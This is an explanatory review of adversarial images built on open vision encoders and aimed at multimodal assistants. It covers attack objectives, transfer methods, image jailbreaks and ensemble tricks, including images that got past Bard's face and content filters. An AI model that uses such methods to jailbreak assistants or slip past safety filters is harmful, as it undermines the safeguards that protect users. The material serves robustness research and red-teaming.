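# Adversarial images made on small vision encoders and aimed at large multimodal models

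## Vision encoders, surrogate models and how an attack is scored

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted answer about it. Early work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, found that an image made to fool one classifier often fools another with a different design. This property is called transferability, and Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) review the many attempts to explain and strengthen it in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. Transferability lets attackers prepare an image on a model they can inspect and then use it on a model they cannot.

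Commercial assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini now accept pictures along with text, but their developers keep the weights secret. Without the weights, which are the numbers a network acquires in training, nobody can calculate directly how to alter a picture. Small networks that process images are free to download, but the evidence on whether they can stand in for the large systems looks contradictory. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found almost no transfer between open models when the image was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4o when the image was meant to make the model describe a different picture. The two studies had different aims,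 worked on different kinds of model and counted success differently, so their results can't be compared directly.

### How an encoder turns a picture into numbers

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content. Most encoders in these experiments are vision transformers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images by cutting each image into equal square patches and treating each patch as a token.

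An image of H by W pixels, divided into square patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, 32-pixel patches form a 7 by 7 grid of 49, 16-pixel patches give 196, and 14-pixel patches give 256. The encoder flattens each patch into its colour values (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 for a 16-pixel patch), converts them into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. In the transformer's layers, each patch's vector can then take in information from all the others. One extra token starts with no image content, and its final state summarises the whole image.

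Model names include the encoder's size and patch size. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number after the slash is the patch size, so B/32 is a base-sized encoder with 32-pixel patches. The patch grid is fixed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that even a tiny shift of the picture therefore changes which pixels fall into each patch, and that the change then spreads through all the layers.

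*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a family of encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Each CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output embeddings of the same length (512 numbers for B/32 and B/16, 768 for L/14). Each training step compared 32,768 images with all 32,768 of their captions, which makes about 1.07 billion possible pairs. Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 correct pairs and lowered that of the rest. Pictures that people would caption alike therefore end up with similar embeddings.

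Radford and colleagues found two problems when they tried to use these embeddings to find duplicate images. Different objects that fit the same description, such as two soccer balls, had almost identical embeddings. Two copies of one finely textured picture, of fur or stripes for instance, could have embeddings surprisingly far apart if they had been resized by different methods. The second problem is a mild, accidental version of an adversarial attack, because pixel differences that mean nothing to a person can move the embedding a long way.

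### From encoder to assistant

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual open design, which has three parts. The encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch. The projector, a small network, converts each vector into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer. With an L/14 encoder at 224 pixels, the language model receives 256 vectors for the picture. Developers often train the projector first, with the language model frozen, and then train the two together.

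In this design, the language model receives CLIP's patch vectors, not the summary embedding that CLIP matches to captions. An attacker who uses CLIP alone and changes the summary embedding is therefore relying on the patch vectors to change too. This is plausible because the same layers produce both, but it isn't guaranteed.

Many open VLMs contain CLIP or a closely related encoder. LLaVA, among the most studied, uses CLIP L/14, and MiniGPT-4 uses a larger CLIP variant. Li and colleagues describe the architectures, training data and fine-tuning tasks of commercial models as unknown, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given assistant has a separate encoder and projector. Any explanation of transfer that relies on a shared encoder can therefore be checked on open models but remains a guess for commercial ones.

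The small encoders have few parameters (individual weights). In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) retrained CLIP at several sizes on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and listed the parameter counts. An attack on an image needs only CLIP's image encoder.

| Encoder | Patches at 224 pixels | Parameters, image half | Parameters, both halves |
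|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 49 | 88 million | 151 million |
| B/16 | 196 | 87 million | 150 million |
| L/14 | 256 | 304 million | 428 million |
| H/14 | 256 | 632 million | 986 million |
| g/14 | 256 | – | 1.37 billion |
| G/14 | 256 | – | 2.54 billion |

The language models inside the open VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked have between 2 and 13 billion parameters. The largest is about 150 times the size of a B/16 image encoder. Transfer may be less surprising than this ratio suggests, because nearly all of the extra size is in the language model. In a VLM that joins CLIP L/14 to a 13-billion-parameter language model, the encoder holds about 2% of the parameters and is three and a half times as large as B/16. If the encoder represents a picture wrongly, the language model receives the wrong input, however large it is. The encoder's share of the parameters can't be calculated for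 GPT or Claude.

### Surrogates, budgets and two kinds of goal

The surrogate is the open model on which the attacker optimises the image. The target model is the model the attacker wants to fool but whose weights they cannot access. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model that was not used to make the image. An attacker can also optimise one image against several surrogates at once, called an ensemble, in the hope that whatever works on all of them will work on other models. An encoder-only surrogate is a vision encoder alone. An end-to-end surrogate is a whole open VLM, and the attacker optimises the image to steer the text it produces.

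The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Li and colleagues use ε = 16 for their main results, about 6% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The attacker may change every value by up to this amount, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. Schaeffer and colleagues set no such limit. Some of their images started as random noise, and each value could take any of its 256 levels. Their images failed to transfer even though they could be changed more than the ones that succeeded, and the changes did not have to be invisible.

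The goals differ as well. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image and tries to make the model report its content, so that the model describes a photograph of a dog as, for example, a child eating cake. The model is wrong about the picture but does nothing it would normally refuse to do. An image jailbreak is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and a wrong description doesn't achieve this. The image has to affect a different part of the system, by changing how the language model responds to the words of the request.

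Researchers call an attack universal when one image or one perturbation works in many cases, but the kind of case varies between studies. In work on classifiers, a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model when laid over many pictures. The jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues are universal over prompts, because one image is meant to make a model answer many different harmful requests. The images of Li and colleagues are not universal in either sense, since each is made for one original and one chosen picture.

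### The two objectives

Most encoder-only attacks raise the cosine similarity between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b this is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write f for the encoder, x for the original image, y for the chosen image and δ for the alteration. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

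cos( f(x + δ), f(y) )

as large as possible, with no entry of δ above ε or below −ε. The search goes in small steps. At each one the attacker works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the similarity, nudges all the values accordingly and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. Zhao and colleagues still build on this objective in 2026, against models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

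In a toy example, an encoder takes a two-by-two grey image and outputs two numbers, the brightness of the left column minus the right and the brightness of the top row minus the bottom. The original image is brighter on the left and the chosen image is brighter at the top, so their similarity is 0. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 16. A second encoder, which the attacker never uses, outputs the same two numbers and a third, the difference in brightness between the two diagonals.

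| Image | Pixels (top; bottom) | Attacked encoder | Similarity to chosen image | Second encoder | Similarity to chosen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 135, 135; 105, 105 | (0, 60) | 1 | (0, 60, 0) | 1 |
| Original | 140, 100; 130, 110 | (60, 0) | 0 | (60, 0, 20) | 0 |
| Alteration A | 156, 116; 114, 94 | (60, 64) | 0.73 | (60, 64, 20) | 0.71 |
| Alteration B | 126, 116; 114, 124 | (0, 4) | 1.00 | (0, 4, 20) | 0.20 |

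Alteration A brightens the top row by 16 and darkens the bottom row by 16. The four shifts add up to 64 in the second number, enough to outweigh the original 60. An attacker with 150,528 values to shift can add up far more. Alteration B stays within the same budget and reaches a perfect score on the attacked encoder by flattening the picture until only a faint difference between top and bottom is left. B nearly fails on the second encoder, while A transfers almost intact. Real encoders are not linear and output hundreds of numbers, but a high score on the attacked encoder can still go with poor transfer. When Li and colleagues compared ways of matching the two pictures, the method that reached the highest similarity transferred worst.

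End-to-end attacks use a different objective. The attacker has a list of prompts, each with a wanted response, and looks for the image x that makes the responses likely. Schaeffer and colleagues minimise

L(x) = − Σ log p(response | prompt, x)

where the sum runs over all pairs of prompt and response and over every VLM in the ensemble. A VLM produces text token by token, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its probability is 0.01 and it adds 4.6 to the sum (with natural logarithms). An image that lifts each token to 0.9 brings the probability to 0.73 and the contribution down to 0.3.

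To compute the needed changes, the attacker must trace the effect of each pixel through the encoder, the projector and the language model. The image can therefore exploit peculiarities of any of the three, including ones no other VLM shares. The cosine objective involves only the encoder, but it gives the attacker no direct way to target a particular sentence, let alone compliance with a request.

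### What counts as success

Attacks on classifiers are easy to score. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of images that fool the target model, out of those that fool the surrogate. An assistant answers in free text, so a person or an automated check has to decide whether the answer is the one the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that pass this test, which differs between studies.

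Li and colleagues have the assistant describe both the altered image and the chosen one. A second language model, the judge, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. That cut-off is lenient, because on the scale they gave the judge, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that the texts share a general theme, while texts that share a main subject score 0.5 or higher.

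Their other measure, the keyword matching rate (KMR), is stricter and depends less on a judge's opinion. People first label each chosen image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checks which of them appear in the assistant's description, accepting near-synonyms, and the researchers reviewed a fifth of its output by hand. The three thresholds are a quarter of the keywords, half of them, and all of them. The description "a child beside a cake" matches two of the three keywords, so it passes only the first two thresholds. Scores depend heavily on the measure and threshold. One set of images shown to GPT-4o had an ASR of 95% with the judge, and a KMR of 82%, 54% and 13% at the three thresholds.

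Jailbreaks need a different measure, because an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe how harmful and how helpful each answer was, then grade it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful-yet-helpful). They rescaled the grades to 0 to 1. Nonsense does not count as a success under this method. They also tried two automatic classifiers but rejected them because the results often differed from their own judgments of the answers.

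The harmful-yet-helpful score means little without a baseline. With an unoptimised image, the models already scored about 15% in one experiment and about 30% in another, so only the rise above that level is due to the attack. The score measures how bad the answers were, while an ASR measures the share of attempts that passed the test, so a score of 40% is not equivalent to an ASR of 40%.

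## Early attacks from CLIP on open models and Google's Bard

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4's image input, and the first targeted attacks from CLIP on large vision-language models (VLMs) were aimed at open models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP and BLIP, another open model trained on pictures and captions, to alter images. They then showed the images to six VLMs with 224 million to 14 billion parameters. Later papers call the attack AttackVLM.

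### Matching a picture with a caption or with another picture

Each attempt paired a photograph with an unrelated caption, and the VLM was supposed to answer with something close to that caption. CLIP embeds both text and images, which gives an attacker two ways to go about this. Write f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, x for the photograph, δ for the alteration and c for the caption. The direct way is to raise the similarity between picture and caption,

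f(x + δ) · g(c)

The indirect way is to have an image generator (Stable Diffusion in the main experiments) draw a picture h(c) of the caption, and then to match picture with picture:

f(x + δ) · f(h(c))

The budget was ε = 8, and on a single GPU either version took less than a second per image.

Image-to-text matching, the direct method, scored much better on the surrogate. With CLIP B/32, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.14 to the caption, and the picture drawn from the caption had 0.31. Image-to-image matching reached 0.30, while image-to-text matching reached 0.57. The photograph doctored by image-to-text matching therefore scored almost twice as high as an actual illustration of the caption, which suggests that the optimisation had found a quirk of the encoder.

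The order reversed on the other models. The table gives the similarity between the VLM's answer and the caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

| Target model | Parameters | Unaltered photograph | Image to text | Image to image | Image to image, plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
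| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Matching picture with picture worked better than matching picture with caption on all six models. Zhao, Pang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: matching with a caption exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share. They also point to research suggesting that models like CLIP treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words, so similarity to a caption is a loose guide to what a picture shows. Most later attacks match picture with picture.

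The gains from transfer were uneven. The largest was on BLIP, which also served as a surrogate, so it may not be transfer in the strict sense. LLaVA's score rose by only 0.012 even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder, so a surrogate from the same family does not guarantee transfer. The last column adds a second stage, in which the attacker sends the target model many slightly varied copies of the image and adjusts the image based on which answers come closer to the caption. The "surprisingly high success rate" in the paper's summary refers to the two stages combined. The second stage needs repeated access to the target model, and it accounts for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA and Img2Prompt.

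### Bard and its rivals

By the autumn of 2023 commercial assistants accepted pictures too. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in September and added GPT-4V, the first GPT-4 with image input, in October. Their image attack had an easier goal than AttackVLM's, because any wrong description would do. Instead of pulling the embedding towards a chosen picture, they pushed it away from the original, making

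Σ ‖ fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ‖²

as large as possible over three encoders, with ε = 16. The encoders came from a plain vision transformer (B/16), CLIP and BLIP-2. An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant got the main object wrong, as when Bard took a panda's face for a painting of a woman's. Errors about colour, number or background did not count. Bard failed on 22 of 100 images and refused to describe another five.

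The optimisation, known as SSA-CWA, combined two methods for improving transfer. The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for flat optima, which are images whose attack score stays high when the image changes slightly. These transfer better because different encoders give high scores to similar but slightly displaced regions of possible images. An image at a narrow peak for one encoder may therefore score much lower on another, while an image in a broad high-scoring region still scores high. Among flat optima, CWA favours those where the optima of the three surrogates lie close together.

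At each step, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) separates the image into coarse and fine patterns (its low and high frequencies), randomly changes their strengths and converts the result back into pixels. The attacker therefore optimises against a slightly different input each time. Gu and colleagues explain that random transformations of this type keep the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate. An early transformation of this type, which randomly resized and padded the image, made attacks slightly weaker on the surrogate but stronger on other models.

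Using an ensemble also seems to have helped, though the evidence is thin. In a trial on 20 images, single encoders fooled Bard at most once, pairs two or three times, and all three together four times. Dong and colleagues also tried three whole VLMs as surrogates, optimising the image to make them produce a chosen wrong sentence. This fooled Bard on 10 of 100 images, compared with 22% for the encoder attack. They suggest that the encoder attack did better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and Bard's language model is probably far larger than the open ones. But the surrogates alone can't explain the gap, because the VLM attack had to produce a particular sentence, while the encoder attack only had to make Bard's description wrong.

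The images made on the three encoders worked better on most of Bard's rivals:

| Assistant | Main object wrong | Refused | Main object wrong, unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Bing Chat refused to describe some images because it detected noise in them. GPT-4V never refused. Dong and colleagues attribute its higher attack success rate to this difference, since GPT-4V often described the altered images vaguely where Bing Chat would have refused, so some vague answers appear to have counted as successes.

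Bard also had one filter that rejected pictures of people and another that rejected violent or pornographic pictures. Images optimised on three open face detectors rarely got past the face filter at ε = 16 (4% and 8% on two collections of portraits). At ε = 32, the rate on the lower-resolution collection rose to 38%. The other filter let through 36 of 100 prohibited images after the same embedding attack used on descriptions. Open filters of this type are often simple classifiers built on CLIP, so disturbing the embedding would be enough to mislead them.

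### A generator trained on 400 million images

AttackVLM and SSA-CWA both run a new optimisation for every image. Gu and colleagues contrast such optimisation-based attacks with generation-based ones, in which the attacker trains a network once and then uses it to produce perturbations directly. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) applied the generation-based approach to VLMs. They used the images but not the captions from LAION-400M, a version of LAION with 400 million images.

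During training, a frozen CLIP B/32 encoder turns an image from the collection into an embedding of 512 numbers. The generator converts these numbers into a perturbation within the budget (ε = 16), which is added to a different, randomly picked image. CLIP then embeds the combined picture, and the generator learns to make that embedding match the first image's. This requires no labels or hand-picked targets, because each image serves as its own target.

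For a batch of images, let zᵢ be the embedding of image i and z′ᵢ the embedding of the random picture that carries its perturbation. The generator minimises the average over the batch of

− log [ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over the whole batch and τ sets how heavily near misses count. Suppose there are three images, τ is 0.1, and the first has a similarity of 0.5 to its own disguised picture and 0.3 and 0.2 to the other two. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss 0.17. If its own similarity were only 0.3, the loss would be 0.86. A perturbation therefore has to resemble its own image more than the rest of the batch, and one that pushed every picture towards the same bland embedding would score badly.

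Once trained, AnyAttack's generator makes a perturbation from the target image alone, so an attacker can add the same perturbation to any photograph. In this sense AnyAttack's perturbations are universal, unlike AttackVLM's.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on smaller datasets with two more encoders as surrogates, both trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In a test where a model judges whether a sentence fits an image, adding these surrogates raised the attack's success rate from 17.5% to 44.8%. An older attack designed for image classifiers reached 24.8%, more than AnyAttack with CLIP alone. A generator trained from scratch on the small datasets, without the long pre-training, did much worse.

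AnyAttack tested commercial models with 100 target images. It showed each assistant an altered picture together with the text belonging to the target image and asked how relevant the text was. An answer of "partially relevant" counted as a success. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. This test is easier to pass than an open request for a description because the question supplies the wanted text. However, AttackVLM scored only 0% to 2% on the same question, so the assistants were not simply agreeing with any text they were given.

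### The same attacks in later tests

Li and colleagues repeated all three attacks in 2025 as baselines for their own attack, M-Attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues did the same in 2026 on six newer commercial models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at ε = 16, based on a judge's ratings of the assistants' free-form descriptions.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Six models of 2026 |
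|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–5% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% | 10–26% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% | 19–49% |

AttackVLM's failure is the best-supported result here. Two research groups found it using different tests, and it held when Zhao, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on 1,000 pairs of images and five of the six models (1% to 4%). The original paper's small budget doesn't explain the failure, because doubling ε from 8 to 16 made no real difference in Li and colleagues' test. AttackVLM also does poorly on InternVL3.5-8B, a recent open model, where it got a quarter of the keywords right in 13% of attempts. That is probably close to what chance matches produce, because AttackVLM does about as well on the commercial models of 2026 even at ε = 4, where its success rate is 2% or less.

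In the retests, SSA-CWA had to imitate a chosen picture, whereas in the Bard study it only had to make the description wrong, so its low retest figures don't contradict that study. The rise in its figures between 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret because both the judge and the assistants changed. SSA-CWA is also slow, taking about nine minutes per image on one GPU, compared with 22 seconds for M-Attack.

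AnyAttack is the only one of the three that transfers substantially, but it needs a visible perturbation. Its success rate on GPT-4o drops from 42% at ε = 16 to 13% at ε = 8 and 5% at ε = 4. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed ten people 40 images altered by four attacks, told them that half had been altered, and asked them to pick out those 20. The participants picked AnyAttack's images 84% of the time, SSA-CWA's 54%, and M-Attack's about 30%. Since every image had been altered, these figures show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to one another. Ordinary JPEG compression also reduced AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o to 5%.

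### Even noise and vague answers

Li and colleagues examined the failed images and found that the perturbations followed a nearly uniform distribution. No part of the picture stood out, and the changes contained little recognisable content. AttackVLM's perturbations showed almost nothing of the chosen image, while those of SSA-CWA and AnyAttack showed rough shapes without fine detail.

Some of the assistants' answers correctly described neither the original picture nor the one chosen as the target, and called the image "blurry" or "abstract". The table gives the share of these vague answers among failed attempts.

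| Assistant | AttackVLM | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 21% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 75% | 76% |

Li and colleagues conclude that an assistant may either ignore a perturbation or detect something odd without being able to interpret it. They report around 20% vague answers overall, but the rate varied widely between assistants. Vague answers were common on Gemini, and typical for two of the attacks. Most failures on GPT-4o and Claude were not vague, which is consistent with the perturbation having little effect. Li and colleagues count a vague answer as a failure because it doesn't match the chosen image, whereas in the Bard study it could count as a wrong description and therefore a successful attack. This may explain part of the gap between SSA-CWA's 45% success rate on GPT-4V and its 9% on GPT-4o.

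The proposed cause is that these attacks compare whole images. An image's embedding can be very close to the target's even if its pixels contain none of the target's details. Similarly, image-to-text matching reached 0.57 on CLIP but transferred poorly. M-Attack instead compares cropped regions to force such details into the perturbation.

AttackVLM's own results complicate this explanation. Zhao, Pang and colleagues had taken perturbations that made an open model give the attacker's intended answer, magnified them tenfold and run them through a captioning model. Neither the pattern nor the caption was related to the target, which they took as a sign that VLMs are inherently vulnerable. So an attack can succeed without recognisable detail. Such detail may matter mainly when the attacked model differs so much from the surrogate that patterns specific to one encoder no longer transfer.

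## A study of forty open models in which jailbreak images did not transfer

AttackVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack change how a model describes a picture. In 2023 other researchers began optimising image jailbreaks on whole VLMs. The images nearly always worked on the model under attack. Results on other models were weak or contradictory, and the early studies covered too few models to explain why.

### First attempts on a handful of models

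Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised an image to make a model likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The image also made the model more willing to help with violence and disinformation, topics the sentences did not cover. To test transfer, they gave three open models 1,225 text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, along with an image made on one of the three. The table gives the share of continuations that were toxic.

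| Image made on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 35% | 34% | 9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67% | 58% | 18% |
| InstructBLIP | 52% | 61% | 21% |
| LLaVA | 45% | 47% | 52% |

Toxicity rose by 9 to 23 points on models that the attacker had not used to make the images. These figures overstate typical transfer, because Qi and colleagues report the strongest of four images for each pair of models. Transfer was also highest between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which contain the same language model. A model that continues a toxic text with more toxic text has not necessarily become willing to answer harmful requests.

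*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter test, in which the image had to make the model output one exact sentence whatever the user asked. Images made on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never worked on the other. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2, although on BLIP-2 it did lower the loss for the wanted sentence from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that is an average per token, a typical token's probability rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%, still far too low to produce a whole sentence. Bailey and colleagues did not expect the methods of AttackVLM or the Bard study to help, because those attacks change the data in a picture, whereas theirs hides instructions in it.

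Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, then tested both kinds of image with 1,445 harmful questions. On MiniGPT-4, the model they had used to make the images, the share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 34% with one method and 37% with the other. On four other open models the share changed by less than three points, sometimes falling, and on GPT-4V it stayed at 0%. Images could still jailbreak the other open models if they contained the request as readable text. FigStep, which uses such images and involves no optimisation, raised the share of harmful answers by 8 to 26 points on all five open models, though it barely affected GPT-4V.

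Niu and colleagues claimed in early 2024 that their optimised images did transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this for several reasons. Niu's group counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report how often the models refused without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that LLaVA gave nearly the same answer to the request in the group's showcase example when it was given no image at all.

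### The models, the images and the requests

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know which properties of two models determine whether an image transfers between them. They used more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic suite, whose members have known differences in vision encoder, language model, training data or training procedure. They also built 18 new ones by joining each of six language models to three different vision components. The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP with a different training objective) and a combination of SigLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without captions. Only some of the language models had gone through safety training.

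Each image measured 512 by 512 pixels and began as random noise or as an ordinary photograph. The optimisation ran for 50,000 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the harmful requests and the wanted answers from three datasets:

- AdvBench, a standard collection, supplied 416 pairs for training and 104 for testing. Its answers always begin with "Sure" and restate the request.
- A selection of the same size came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke Anthropic's models. Schaeffer and colleagues edited the answers by hand to make them harmful.
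- A generated set had 48,000 training pairs and 12,000 test pairs on 51 harmful topics. Claude 3 Opus wrote the requests and Llama 3 the answers.

Varied training data guards against a known failure in which an image trained only on AdvBench may make the model say "Sure" without answering. Bailey and colleagues suspected that this had happened with some of their images.

### Thirty single models and three ensembles

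Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. They jailbroke every model within 500 steps, 1% of the full run, and models whose language component had gone through safety training took no longer to jailbreak than the rest. This suggests that safety training in text does little to defend against images, although building a VLM from a language model is known to undo part of that training.

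On all other models, the harmful-yet-helpful scores stayed close to those for the unoptimised image. This was true even when a model had the same encoder or language model as the one used to make the image, and regardless of which dataset supplied the requests or whether the image had started as noise or as a photograph. The encoder result matters most here because many accounts of transfer start from the idea that models with the same encoder process images the same way, yet sharing an encoder was not enough for these images to transfer.

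When adversarial images transfer poorly between image classifiers, attackers usually optimise them on more surrogate models. Schaeffer and colleagues built three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimised one image for each ensemble. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, even on requests that weren't in the training set, but it jailbroke no other models. Optimising an image for eight models took about as many steps as for one and reached the same loss. This suggests that the seven extra models ruled out few of the images available to the attacker, since the search should otherwise have become harder.

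### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between ordinary models, so they looked at models that were almost the same. They took a VLM with a CLIP L/14 encoder and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, and compared it with variants that started from identical weights, including the same random initial projector weights, and differed in only one detail of the later training.

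| Variant | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | – | about 87.5% |
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Training in two stages instead of one | – | no transfer |

The variants with extra data were trained on all of the attacked model's data plus one or two more collections of pictures and instructions. Transfer to them was partial but clear.

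For the second comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues made an adversarial image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model, after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The effect shrank with each further stretch of training, and little was left after three passes. They also mention that scores often vary by 10 points either way just because the models sample their answers at random, so a rise from 30% to 40% is hard to tell from chance.

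The failure with two-stage training is odder. The two-stage model had the usual first round of training for the projector alone, which the attacked model skipped. Both models started from the same weights, and neither training procedure changes the encoder, so their encoders were identical. Yet an image that jailbroke the attacked model had no effect on the two-stage model.

The last experiment used all nine of these near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues picked one as the target and optimised the image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with the number of surrogates, and with eight it came close to the judge's maximum score. The exception was again the two-stage model, on which even eight surrogates had no effect. The three earlier ensembles also had eight models each, so the number of surrogates cannot explain the difference. The surrogates have to resemble the target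 closely, though Schaeffer and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of "highly similar".

An outsider has no such set of closely related models for GPT or Claude. In some tests, the ensemble even included versions of the target from both earlier and later in its training. The finding is more worrying for companies that adapt a public model and keep the result private, because an attacker can download the original.

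### Attacks on the descendants of a public model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They made images on the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the public model Qwen2-VL, then tested the images on copies they had trained further on 3,927 safety examples. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained the wanted opening words and no stock refusal phrase, which is a looser test than having a judge assess the whole answer. Ranges in the table cover four perturbation budgets.

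| Parts trained further | Plain image, 2B | Plain image, 7B | Full attack, 2B | Full attack, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the public model) | 80–95% | 85–99% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% | 99% | 93% |
| Language model and projector | 24–47% | 43–65% | 99% | 93% |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 0% | 97% | 89% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 96% | 87% |

The full attack simulates an ensemble of similar models by adding fresh random noise to the encoder's weights at every step, so the image has to work on many slightly different encoders. It also adds an instruction to the text of the request, so its success isn't due to the image alone. On the fully retrained 7B model, its success rate fell from 87% to 2% without the noise and to 18% without the instruction.

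This extends the "highly similar" result to a more practical attack, because the attacker needs only the public ancestor model and can simulate models related to it. However, Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about their failures. One is that an image leaves the attacker too much freedom. They compare it with GCG, a 2023 attack that appends a string of optimised text to a request. GCG's strings, made on open language models, had worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has

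160,000^20 ≈ 10^104

possible versions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 levels for each value, has

256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,894,000

An example with invented numbers shows how this could prevent transfer. Suppose that only one image in 10^10,000 jailbreaks a given model, and that different models have unrelated weaknesses. About 10^1,814,000 images would then jailbreak all eight models of an ensemble, so the attacker would find one easily, but only one in 10^10,000 of those would work on a ninth model. In the experiments, too, eight models were as easy to jailbreak as one, and success on eight did not predict success on another. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles are unlikely to be enough and that attackers may need tighter constraints on the image or a better optimiser.

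Qi and colleagues had made a similar count for smaller images in 2023 to explain why images are so much easier to optimise than text. On this view, the same freedom to vary an image makes an attack easy to build on the surrogate model but ineffective on other models.

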